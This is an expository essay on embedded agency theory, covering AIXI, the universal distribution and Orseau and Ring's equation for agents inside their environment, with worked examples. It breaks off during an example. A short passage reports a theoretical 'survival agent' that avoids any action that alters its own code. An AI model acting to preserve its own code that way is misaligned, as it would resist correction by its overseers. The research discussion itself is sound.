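# The unspecified distribution in embedded agency: predicting futures from the past without a way to compute the probabilities

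## Agents outside their environment and the universal distribution

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act in. A robot or a trading program runs on hardware that is part of its environment, which can damage the hardware or overwrite its data. Most mathematical theories of rational action leave this out and treat the agent as separate from the world, exchanging signals with it through an interface.

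In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) defined the best agent for the case where the environment stores, computes and can rewrite the agent. Their definition depends on a probability distribution, ρ (rho), which gives the probability of each possible next state of the agent's part of the world given all its earlier states, but they give no procedure for computing its values. The older theory, in which the agent is outside its environment, has a candidate for such a distribution. This is the universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and which is the starting point for much of the work on ρ.

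### The loop, the history and the value of a policy

The older theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. At each time step the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability of each next action for every history. An environment μ gives the probability of each next percept for every history and action.

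*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a game. Each round, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the policy "always guess one" earns 50 cents a round on average, compared with 25 cents for "always guess none". If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing two earns more on average. The player does not know the bias and has to infer it from earlier rounds, which is why a policy takes the whole history as its input.

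Rewards per step are not enough to rank two policies. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per step from then on. The first agent is ahead after 100 steps, with a total of about 90 against 36, but behind after 1,000, with 900 against 936. Ranking them requires deciding how much future rewards count, usually by discounting, which gives each time step t a weight γ_t such that the weights have a finite sum. Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead.

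Orseau and Ring use a slightly more general set-up. In place of the reward they put a utility function u, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history itself; reward is the special case in which u reads the number off the latest percept. The value of a policy is then the expected sum of discounted utility, and one can write it recursively:

V(π, h) = Σ_a π(a | h) · Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · [ γ_t · u(hae) + V(π, hae) ]

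The first sum averages over the actions the policy might take, and the second averages over the percepts that might follow. The bracket adds the utility of this step to the value of continuing from the longer history hae. In the coin game, with weights that add up to one, "always guess one" has a value of 0.5. The designer chooses π, u and the weights, but μ is a fact about the world, and an agent that does not know μ needs a substitute for it.

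### Predicting a string from its beginning

Anything that a computer can store is a string of bits, so learning an environment comes down to predicting how a string continues. Let ρ(x) be the probability that the sequence begins with the string x. The probability that y comes next, once x has appeared, is the ratio

ρ(y | x) = ρ(xy) / ρ(x)

One example is a source that is equally likely to be a fair coin or a device that prints only 1s. The string 111 has probability ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅛ = 9/16, and each of the other seven three-bit strings has probability 1/16. The probability of 11 is the sum of the probabilities of 110 and 111, which is 10/16. So after 11, the chance of another 1 is 9/16 divided by 10/16, or 9/10. After 10, the chance of a 1 is 1/16 divided by 2/16, or ½.

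The forecast comes from the ratio alone, with no separate learning rule. This ρ is a mixture, a weighted sum of candidate distributions, and updating the weights gives the same forecast. The update multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the data, then divides by the probability that the mixture gave. After 11, the all-ones device has weight ½ · 1 ÷ (10/16) = 4/5 and the coin has weight 1/5, so the chance of a 1 is again 9/10. A single 0 reduces the device's weight to zero, and no later data can raise it.

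A mixture of two candidates can learn two things. Solomonoff's idea was to include every hypothesis that a computer can express. Fix a universal machine U, one that can run the programs of any other machine, and feed it coin flips as its program. The universal distribution M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Since a given program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|),

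M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Conditioning on x removes every program whose output departs from x and scales up the weights of the rest in proportion. If only a ten-bit and a thirteen-bit program remained and they disagreed about the next bit, the shorter program's prediction would be eight times as probable as the longer one's. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that M is also a mixture in the earlier sense, over candidates that may themselves be random, with a weight that halves for each extra bit needed to describe the candidate. The mixture therefore includes biased coins as well as fixed patterns.

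Legg and Hutter illustrate why brevity should count for so much with the test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but it continues with 58. Since the data cannot exclude this polynomial, 10 is the better answer only because of a prior preference for simple rules, which M expresses numerically.

### When the predictions converge

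Suppose the process P that generates the data has a positive weight c in the mixture. Then ρ(x) is at least c · P(x) for every string x, because the other candidates can only add to the total. This condition is called a "grain of truth", and it makes learning succeed.

Leike gives a short argument for the case where the source has no randomness. A forecaster always names the symbol that ρ rates most probable. When the forecast is wrong, the true symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the probability that ρ gives to the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. But that probability cannot fall below c, because the true source keeps contributing its original weight, c. The forecaster therefore makes at most log₂(1/c) errors over an infinite sequence. A forecaster using M makes at most 100 errors on a sequence that a 100-bit program prints.

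Even someone who knows a random source's distribution makes errors when predicting it. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that if such a person makes E errors, M's expected number of errors exceeds E by at most a term of order √E. M's probabilities also converge for statements about the whole infinite future, such as "every raven ever observed will be black", although the evidence at any moment is finite.

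This guarantee has two limits. Switching to a different universal machine changes every program's length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two machines, but Leike warns that this constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. Convergence also holds only with probability 1, which allows exceptions. In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik show that some versions of M fail to converge on certain sequences that are random by the standard definition.

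Without the grain of truth, the result can fail. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor rated less likely, so the predictor errs at every step (ties aside). For M, the error bound implies that no program prints this sequence, because M makes only a limited number of errors on any sequence that a program prints. It follows that no program computes M either, since such a program could be used to print the sequence by choosing the less likely bit each time.

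### Degrees of computability

M cannot be calculated exactly, but "uncomputable" covers very different situations, and which one applies depends on the proposal for ρ.

A function is computable if a program can calculate its value to any requested accuracy and then stop, as with the three-bit distribution above. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approach its value from below, with no known bound on the remaining error. M is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs in turn, a little at a time, and add 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never decreases, but there is no known bound on how much further it will rise, because a program that hasn't yet printed x may still do so or may run forever without printing it.

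Limit computability is a weaker requirement. The program's guesses must converge, but they may move in either direction, and no signal marks when they have settled. For example, a program can guess whether another program runs forever by answering "yes" until that program halts and "no" from then on. Its answer is eventually correct in every case, but nobody who sees a "yes" can tell whether it is final. The conditional probabilities M(xy)/M(x) are limit-computable because they are ratios of two totals that both keep rising.

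A semimeasure is like an ordinary probability distribution, except that the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next bit may add up to less than one. For example, if a machine prints 1 next with probability ½, prints 0 with probability ¼ and otherwise prints nothing more, these probabilities add up to ¾. M is a semimeasure because some programs print x and then nothing more.

### AIXI and Legg's measure of intelligence

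Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the agent that results when the universal distribution takes the place of the unknown environment. Each hypothesis is now a program q that reads actions and prints percepts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice of action at step k, for an agent that plans up to step m, in a form equivalent to this:

a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ_(e_k) … max over a_m of Σ_(e_m) [ r_k + … + r_m ] · W

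where W is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q, of length ℓ(q), that print the percepts e_1 … e_m when they read the actions a_1 … a_m. The formula is easiest to follow from the right. For one complete future, W is the weight of the programs that agree with that future and with the recorded past, and the bracket is the reward it would bring. Going backwards in time, the calculation adds up over percepts, which the agent does not control, and takes the maximum over actions, which it does. The outermost step returns the action to take now. Programs that contradict the recorded past add nothing to W, so the conditioning happens inside the sum.

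Shane Legg's intelligence measure uses the same ingredients to give marks to any policy at all:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the value of π in μ from the start, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum covers computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so rewards need no discounting. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because it excels in one fairly complex environment but fails in very simple ones. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI has the highest possible score because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations.

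There are good reasons to doubt that either construction should be the standard for acting well. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure depends on the choice of universal machine and favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost all of the score. Leike's objection to AIXI seems more serious. In pure prediction, a badly chosen machine causes a bounded number of errors, because the data keep arriving and correct the weights. But when an agent acts, its actions influence which data it receives. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior under which a Bayesian agent sticks to one particular bad policy for as long as that policy yields some reward. The agent may predict the results of that policy well, but it never gathers the evidence that would correct its beliefs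 about other policies.

### The dualistic assumption

AIXI and Legg's measure both assume that the agent is outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and nothing in the game can directly alter his brain. They call such agents dualistic. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment overwrites it. Leike observes that the assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often not for real-world agents.

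The value equation expresses the assumption that the agent is outside its environment by using two separate factors, π(a | h) and μ(e | h, a). The environment can influence the agent's next action by changing what it perceives, but it cannot change the rule π. Nor does it carry out the computation that π requires. A separate machine does that, and the environment does not advance until the machine finishes, however long that takes. AIXI is an extreme case because its environments are computable and the agent is not. Orseau and Ring remark that an agent built to AIXI's specification would compute forever and never take an action.

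They also call such an agent immortal. The AIXI formula shows why, since it maximises over later actions whatever the percepts are. Even if the percepts indicate that a truck is about to crush the computer, every future in the calculation, including those after the truck hits, still contains a next action for AIXI to choose. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may tend toward highly risky behaviour if it does not recognise that its memory or computing device might be altered.

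## How Orseau and Ring put the agent inside the environment

Orseau and Ring arrive at their equation by removing the older theory's unrealistic assumptions one at a time. They first remove unlimited computing power, then the agent's private memory, and finally its private computer. Orseau described the resulting problem in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Given a block of memory on some computer or robot in a realistic environment, the problem is to find the initial setting of its bits that gives the best expected future, by some measure of utility.

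### Bounded optimality

The limits on computing power come from Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which proposed a standard of rationality that a real machine can meet. They divide an agent into a program and the machine that runs it, which they call the architecture. At each time step the architecture runs the program for a fixed, short period, updates its internal state and sends an action to the environment. The environment does not pause while the program calculates. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of the period, the architecture sends an empty action or repeats the previous one, and the program continues its calculation in the next step.

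Chess shows why this matters. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would find the best move in any position, but under tournament rules it would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore do not look for the best rule from percepts to actions, which may be a rule that no program can follow fast enough. They look for the best program:

p* = argmax of V(p, M, E) over all programs p that the machine M can run

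V(p, M, E) is the expected utility of the history produced when machine M runs program p, averaged over a set of environments E. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 possible programs. At least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters, so a bounded-optimal chess program exists, although nobody knows which one it is.

In simple cases one can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian discuss a mail-sorting machine that has to send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives, and that can use procedures of different speed and quality. With a known deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If every unit of time carries a fixed penalty instead, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting its total penalty. Suppose three procedures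 take 10, 40 and 100 milliseconds and have qualities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. With a deadline of 50 milliseconds, the second is best. With no deadline but a penalty of 0.01 per millisecond, the net qualities are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.05, so the first is best.

Orseau and Ring keep the utility function outside the agent throughout their theory. It defines the designer's problem, and the winning program need not represent it.

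### Programs that choose their successors

Orseau and Ring then combine bounded optimality with Legg's measure. Their agent runs on a universal machine that allows it a fixed number of computation steps per interaction and l bits of memory, which must hold both its source code and its working data. The agent may also rewrite itself. At time t, its policy π_t reads the latest observation and outputs an action a_t and the program π_(t+1) that will be its policy at the next step. If the agent exceeds its limits, the machine uses default values instead.

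The new program might be a copy of the old one with the latest observation written into it. This is how the agent remembers anything at all, since it no longer receives the whole history as an input, as the dualistic policy did. Its value is

V(π_t, h) = Σ_(a_t, π_(t+1)) π_t(a_t, π_(t+1) | o_(t−1)) · Σ_(o_t) ρ(o_t | h, a_t) · [ γ_t · u(h a_t o_t) + V(π_(t+1), h a_t o_t) ]

This equation has the same form as the dualistic value equation, except that the program's output includes its successor, and the last term is the value of continuing with that successor. The best agent is the initial program π_1 with the highest value at the start, when h is empty. A good program therefore has to choose both good actions and good future versions of itself, within the same limits.

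This equation replaces the unknown environment μ with ρ, which Orseau and Ring define here as a mixture that gives positive weight to every environment in a broad class. This makes the equation uncomputable. The agent it selects is still computable because it is a program that runs within fixed limits, so the uncomputable work now falls to whoever selects the agent.

### Space embedding

In the framework described so far, nothing in the environment can change the agent's program. Orseau points out in the interview that if a robot's sensors and motors belong to the environment, such a dualistic agent can still predict that a falling anvil will destroy them and end its rewards. But it cannot foresee damage to the process that chooses its actions. He considers the older framework safe to use as long as the robot's brain is unbreakable, does not age, and is immune to influences such as heat and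 magnetic fields.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an intermediate version, in which the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it. One of the paper's agents, the survival agent, has a utility of 1 at every step at which its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will stop exploring in some environments, such as one that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes action 0 and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

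In the 2012 paper this arrangement becomes "space embedding". The agent's code and memory are in the environment, but the outside device still does the agent's computing and returns the result immediately, however long the calculation. At each step the agent's program outputs an ordinary action and a candidate for its next program. The environment receives both and returns an ordinary observation and the program the agent will actually run. The program it returns may differ from the candidate because an engineer has installed an update or a fault has changed a bit.

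With this change, the separate channels for actions and observations become unnecessary. If the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, it can write observations there too. If it can read the memory, the agent can leave its actions there. Orseau and Ring therefore drop both channels and treat everything that passes between the agent and the environment as the contents of the shared memory:

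V(π_t, h) = Σ_(π'_t) π_t(π'_t) · Σ_(π_(t+1)) ρ(π_(t+1) | h, π_t, π'_t) · [ γ_t · u(h π_t π'_t π_(t+1)) + V(π_(t+1), h π_t π'_t) ]

Here π'_t is what the agent's program writes, π_(t+1) is what the environment turns it into, and h is the record of all earlier pairs. The utility function now takes this record as its input. Since π_(t+1) includes anything the agent has observed, ρ now has to predict the agent's own code as well as its percepts.

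Such an agent can in principle predict that humans will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring say that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can do so. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Its designers could add a protocol for outsiders to submit new code with a proof, but that would cover only changes the machine has checked and accepted.

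### The environment that punishes one agent

Space embedding also removes the guarantee that two programs that always act alike get the same treatment. A dualistic environment cannot tell such programs apart because it receives only their actions. An environment that contains the agent's code can single out a particular program by comparing the agent's code with that program's.

For any reinforcement learner π, there is an environment that gives π a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. Even a copy of π with one unused bit changed would receive the full reward. In the simplest version, the environment checks the agent's code once, at the start, so π cannot raise its reward by rewriting itself later. Learning does not help either, because the reward does not depend on what π does. As a result, π never catches up with the other agents. Since such an environment exists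 for every π, no reinforcement learner is asymptotically as good as every other in all environments.

The definition of the best agent still works despite this result because it averages performance over environments, weighted by ρ, rather than requiring success in every one. A punishing environment counts only in proportion to the probability ρ assigns it. If ρ gives more weight to environments with short descriptions, one that singles out a long, patternless program counts for very little, because its description has to include that program. But every program does worse than all the others in some environment, so the ranking of programs depends heavily on ρ.

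### Space-time embedding

Orseau and Ring last drop the assumption that the agent runs on a computer outside the environment. A space-embedded agent can still be an uncomputable program like AIXI, because the device that runs it has unlimited computing power. In the real world, an agent cannot have more computing power or memory than its environment offers.

Orseau and Ring remove the outside device by changing one factor. In the previous equation, π_t(π'_t) is the probability that the agent's program writes π'_t when the device runs it. They replace it with ρ'(π'_t | h, π_t), the probability that the environment produces π'_t when the bits in the agent's memory are π_t. The agent's computation is now a process in the environment like any other.

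Each step therefore consists of two stages, both of which the environment carries out, and one can multiply their probabilities. If the hardware produces a certain candidate with probability 0.8, and the surroundings then leave it intact with probability 0.9, the probability of this sequence is 0.72. Orseau and Ring merge the two stages into one, call the combined distribution ρ again, and obtain the final equation:

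V(π_(1:t−1)) = Σ_(π_t) ρ(π_t | π_(1:t−1)) · [ γ_t · u(π_(1:t)) + V(π_(1:t)) ]

π* = argmax of V(π_1) over all initial programs π_1 of at most l bits

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π_1 is the initial content of the agent's memory, the only thing that the designers choose, and π* is the best choice.
- π_t is the content at time t of the part of the environment that counts as the agent, and the sum runs over all the contents it might have.
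- π_(1:t) is the history π_1, π_2, …, π_t, which takes the place of the record of actions and percepts.
- ρ(π_t | π_(1:t−1)) is the probability that the environment produces π_t next, given all the earlier contents.
- u(π_(1:t)) is the utility of the history up to time t.
- γ_t is the discount weight of time step t, as before.
- V(π_(1:t)) is the expected discounted utility of everything after time t.
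- l is the greatest length in bits that the designers allow for the initial program.

There is no longer an explicit limit on computation steps. If the hardware is slow, the memory will contain a half-finished calculation when the next step begins, and ρ already includes the probability of that outcome. An agent can also improve the machine it runs on, for instance by adding processors, because ρ describes how faster hardware affects later states.

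The memory limit, l, remains only for the initial program. Orseau and Ring add it because nothing is known about the environment at the start, and without a limit the best program might be infinitely long. The limit makes the number of candidates finite. They interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the environment determines the agent's length, which may grow far beyond l.

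The dualistic value equation had one factor for the policy and one for the environment, but this one has only ρ. The designers affect the future only through π_1, on which ρ(π_2 | π_1) and every later probability are conditioned. Anything the agent then does, such as reading a sensor or planning a route, appears in the equation only as a sequence of memory contents to which ρ assigns a higher or lower probability.

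Orseau and Ring write that the equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build an artificial general intelligence in our world. They concede that for narrow applications it might be a step backward from Russell's definition, because it hides the loop of actions and observations and makes the agent's behavior harder to reason about.

In the interview, Orseau also tells people who find the framework too difficult to use, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world." Others object that an arbitrary block of bits need not be an agent. He replies that the older framework has room for stones too, as agents that ignore their inputs and always output the same value. He adds that an artificial intelligence might copy itself and spread over many computers and robots, which would make it hard to identify as a single agent with inputs and outputs.

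### The tape and the heart

Orseau and Ring describe such an environment in two ways. In one, the environment is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. One of its several tapes holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other working memory, with no special interface or outside device. A second agent would be on another tape.

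*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) takes the same view of the environment. It assumes an environment that can simulate any algorithm and that simulates the agent through its own state transitions. It then uses this environment as the reference machine for measuring the length of a string's shortest program. This removes the arbitrary choice of universal machine on which the universal distribution depends, but a forecaster could use the method only if they already knew how their environment computes.

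The other picture is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step a live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. The initial program π_1 sets the cells in a small region, perhaps a square with sides of √l cells. The cells around it may start in any state.

Suppose some critical pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 at every step at which the heart is intact, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best initial program is the one whose heart survives for the greatest expected number of steps. Orseau and Ring suggest that if l is large enough, this program may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways. The utility function doesn't reward learning directly,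 so learning would arise only because patterns that learn last longer.

A simplified calculation shows how the equation ranks two candidates. Suppose that a passive pattern loses its heart with probability ½ at each step, while a pattern that detects gliders and avoids them loses it with probability 1/10, and that a broken heart stays broken. Let the weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3 and so on be ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. For the evasive pattern, the probability of an intact heart is 0.9 at time 2 and 0.81 at time 3, so its value is

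¼ · 0.9 + ⅛ · 0.81 + … ≈ 0.41

The same sum is about 0.17 for the passive pattern, so the equation selects the evasive one. The probabilities ½ and 1/10 are values of ρ, and swapping them would reverse the choice even if u, γ and l stayed the same.

The example also shows that knowing an environment's laws is not enough to determine ρ. The rules of the Game of Life are short and deterministic, but the arrangement of the surrounding cells is unknown. The probability that a glider will hit the heart is undefined until someone specifies how likely each arrangement is.

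Orseau and Ring warn that the notation may mislead after the first steps, because the boundary between the agent and its surroundings can blur or vanish, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it started. They suggest viewing the later π_t as a window on whatever part of the environment the utility function depends on. If the utility is the number of live cells anywhere, for example, the window may cover the whole grid, while π_1 remains limited to l bits. A wider window allows the utility function to express more goals, but ρ then has to predict more of the environment.

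### Why the definition contains no self-reference

An agent inside its environment changes the environment by computing. A trading program that forecasts prices one second ahead uses part of that second to compute, so its forecast should allow for the delay. When an agent calculates the consequences of its actions, it therefore has to include the effects of the calculation itself.

Orseau and Ring think that their definition needs no separate account of how an agent models itself. It selects, from all possible initial programs, the one that would have the highest value if the environment ran it, and does not describe how that program reasons. A program that contains a detailed model of itself is judged by the same standard as one that follows fixed reflexes. If modelling itself is worth the time and memory it takes in that environment, the selected program will do so to whatever extent is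 best. Similarly, Russell and Subramanian's definition does not state how far ahead the best chess program should look.

The argument succeeds as a point about the definition because the comparison of programs takes place outside the environment and uses none of its time or memory. But anyone carrying out the comparison would be inside the environment. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, note that an agent deciding on its next version faces the same problem as the original programmers. It would have to establish that its successors will behave well, and the known limits on what formal systems can prove about themselves would then apply to it.

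Orseau and Ring observe that the programmers are part of the environment. They write that genuine choice exists only in the processes that define π_1 before the agent starts to run, though these processes also follow from the environment's initial conditions. The framework therefore makes it possible to ask which environments are most likely to have produced a given agent, whereas in the older theory the agent is present from the first step without explanation.

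### What Orseau and Ring say about ρ

Orseau and Ring's main remark about how to interpret ρ is in a footnote. They consider it equivalent to regard ρ as a single environment or as a mixture of environments. They suggest that, because humans are not certain what the true environment is, it may be best to think of ρ as a universal semimeasure biased with all the knowledge we have or consider relevant. They also accept treating ρ as an accurate, non-universal model of the real world, although they call this arguably unrealistic.

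A biased universal semimeasure must give every hypothesis some weight and needs a rule for deriving those weights from human knowledge. An accurate model needs no such weights, but someone must already have the model. Orseau and Ring do not say how to construct either one.

The footnote also appears early in the derivation, where ρ gives the probability of the next observation after a history of actions and observations. The universal distribution is a natural candidate for that task. By the final equation, ρ gives the probability of the next state of the agent's memory, including the results of the agent's own computation. Orseau and Ring keep the same letter and describe the last change as a loose renaming, but they do not say what the mixture would now combine.

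Orseau and Ring admit in their conclusion that they "greatly lack insight into ρ", which they equate with the universe in which we live. As an example of what such insight would include, they note that our universe allows intelligent agents to persist as patterns across large stretches of space and time, partly because skulls protect them. A distribution that left this out would give wrong estimates of how long any initial program is likely to survive. They hope their work will help identify the information needed to solve the equation.

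Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the gap to the framework's generality. The framework assumes so little that it can express any way of embedding an agent and any way the agent might change. But it also makes no assumption about what the agent observes, and Hibbard's own equations for computing ρ start from a history of observations. He concludes that the framework cannot be the basis of a solution, and turns to agents that learn an approximate model of themselves from their own past.

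## What the equation leaves unspecified

The designers of an agent are free to choose the utility function, the discount weights and the length limit l in Orseau and Ring's final equation. They are not free to choose ρ in the same way, because it has to describe the world, or at least what they know about it. If ρ is a mixture, as Orseau and Ring suggest, one can write it as

ρ(π_t | π_(1:t−1)) = Σ_ν w(ν | π_(1:t−1)) · ν(π_t | π_(1:t−1))

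Here each ν is a possible world, w(ν | π_(1:t−1)) is the weight of that world given the agent's earlier states, and the last factor is the probability that this world produces π_t next. Neither ρ nor V has a value until someone supplies five things:

- the class of possible worlds over which the sum runs;
- the weight of each world at the start;
- a map that takes the complete state of a world and returns π_t, the part that counts as the agent or that the utility function looks at;
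- a procedure for the conditional probabilities, which updates the weights and predicts the next state;
- a decision whether installing π_1 counts as evidence about the world.

Someone who has an accurate model of the real world instead of a mixture still needs the map and the procedure.

### An example with two possible laws

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent's memory contains a heart bit, which is 1 as long as the heart is intact. The designers can install the heart alone or add a shield around it. The agent runs for one step, and the utility is 1 if the heart survives that step and 0 otherwise. One of two laws governs the world. Under law A, gliders arrive from outside and destroy half of all unshielded hearts, while a shield stops every glider. Under law B there are no gliders, but a quarter of all shields collapse and crush the heart. The survival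 probabilities are therefore:

| | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Heart with shield | 1 | 3/4 |

Let w be the weight of law A, so that law B has weight 1 − w. Leaving out the discount weight, which is the same for both agents, the values are

V(shield) = w · 1 + (1 − w) · 3/4 = 3/4 + w/4

V(no shield) = w · 1/2 + (1 − w) · 1 = 1 − w/2

The shield has the higher value when w = 1/2, at 0.875 against 0.75, but the lower value when w = 1/4, at 0.8125 against 0.875. The two values are equal, at 5/6, when w = 1/3. Designers who agree on the utility function, the two laws and all four survival probabilities can still disagree about which agent is best if they choose different values of w.

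### The possible worlds and their weights

The example has two laws only because its description lists only two. Suppose someone adds a law C, under which every shield crushes the heart and every unshielded heart survives. If A and B each have a weight of 0.4 and C has a weight of 0.2, the shield has a value of 0.7 and the heart alone has a value of 0.8. The designers should now leave the shield out, even though A and B still have equal weights.

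For their intelligence measure, Legg and Hutter considered allowing environments with any probability distribution over percepts, but some distributions have no finite description, and most have little structure an agent could learn. They chose the computable ones and noted that there was no evidence that a Turing machine could not simulate the physical universe in this sense.

That choice is harder to defend when the agent is inside the world. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, points out that almost all Turing machines do not contain any given agent, so it would be strange to judge the agent by how well it predicts them. The class could be restricted to machines that contain the agent's program, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to contain an agent's program. Soares also wants the class to include the real world,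 whatever its physics turns out to be. Current theories look computable to any desired precision, but Newtonian physics once seemed right too, and an agent meant to surpass its programmers' science cannot depend on their theories being right.

The real world can also fall outside the class because it contains other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's usual class, the lower semicomputable environments, excludes an environment that contains a second AIXI. Results that assume the true environment is in the class do not apply to such an environment.

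Legg and Hutter observe that an infinite class of worlds rules out a uniform distribution, so some worlds have to count for more than others. Their rule halves a world's weight for each extra bit in its description, and a difference of two bits is enough to reverse the choice in the shield example. If the descriptions of A and B are equally long, w is 1/2 and the shield wins. If A's description is one bit longer, w is 1/3 and the agents tie. If it is two bits longer, w is 1/5 and the heart alone wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Switching to another universal machine can change the lengths by much more than two bits.

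### From the world's state to the agent's state

Each world in the class produces a sequence of complete states, such as all the cells of a Game of Life grid. The equation uses probabilities for π_t, which may be a small part of the grid. The probability of a given π_t is the total probability of all complete states that the map turns into that π_t.

Two maps can give different values for the same physical events. Suppose that under law B, a collapsing shield only pushes the heart into a neighbouring cell without damaging it. With a map that reads the heart's original cell, a displaced heart counts as lost, and a shielded heart survives with probability 3/4 as before. With a map that follows the heart, it survives with probability 1. The shield's value is then 1 whatever w is, which exceeds that of the heart alone as long as law A has any weight.

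Following a pattern requires a criterion for when it is still the same pattern, and the pattern may have copies. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an environment sufficiently larger than the agent might contain copies of the agent, in which case the agent would no longer have well-defined input and output channels. In Orseau and Ring's equation, each copy would be a candidate for π_t. If one copy's heart breaks and another's survives, the utility depends on which copy the map selects.

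Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, treats the map as uncertain too. He applies Orseau and Ring's equation to people, using π_t for the state of a person's brain. A hypothesis is a program that generates the history of a universe and extracts a sequence of brain states from it. Each extra bit halves the hypothesis's weight, whether the bit belongs to the physics or to the extraction. The laws of physics may need only a short program, but the extraction has to specify one brain among everything those laws generate.

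Leuenberger also has to assign probabilities to the present brain state's position in the sequence, because the person has no information about that position. Orseau and Ring avoid this by calling the initial program π_1. But a map for their equation still has to identify when in each world's history the designers install the program.

### Predicting the next state

Suppose that A and B have equal weights, the designers install the shield, and the heart survives the first step. Law A gave this outcome a probability of 1 and law B gave it 3/4. Multiplying by the old weights gives 1/2 and 3/8, which add up to 7/8. After division by this total, A has a weight of 4/7 and B has 3/7. The probability that the heart also survives the next step is

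4/7 · 1 + 3/7 · 3/4 = 25/28

or about 0.89, slightly more than the 0.875 for the first step.

A user can compute the totals with simple arithmetic when there are two laws with known probabilities, but can only approximate them for a class that contains every program, as in the universal distribution.

A user could also choose a different rule. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard has the agent predict using only the program that best explains the history, which is the program q with the highest product of 2^(−|q|) and the probability that q gives to the history. If the two laws have descriptions of the same length, law A is the best explanation after one survival, so Hibbard's rule would put the chance of another survival at 1 instead of 25/28.

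The designers need these forecasts before the agent has run, because V(π_1) is an average over every history that might follow. Those histories begin with π_1 and do not include the designers' knowledge of the world, so that knowledge has to enter through the choice of worlds and weights. Orseau and Ring's remark about a universal semimeasure biased with human knowledge amounts to this. Leuenberger instead updates the universal distribution on the present brain state alone, reasoning that it contains all the knowledge the person now has. That is reasonable for an adult brain, which stores a lifetime of experience, but a newly installed program contains only what its designers wrote.

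### Whether the choice of program is evidence

The calculations so far assume that installing a shield has no bearing on which law holds. But the designers live in the same world as the agent, and the law may affect what they build. Suppose that designers add shields in a quarter of cases under law A and in three-quarters of cases under law B, perhaps because gliders also destroy the materials for making shields. Let law A have a weight of 1/4 before anyone installs anything. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

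| | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| Designers add a shield | 1/16 | 9/16 |
| Designers leave it out | 3/16 | 3/16 |

Given a shield, the probability of law A is 1/16 divided by 10/16, or 1/10. Without one, it is 1/2. The values become

V(shield) = 1/10 · 1 + 9/10 · 3/4 = 0.775

V(no shield) = 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 0.75

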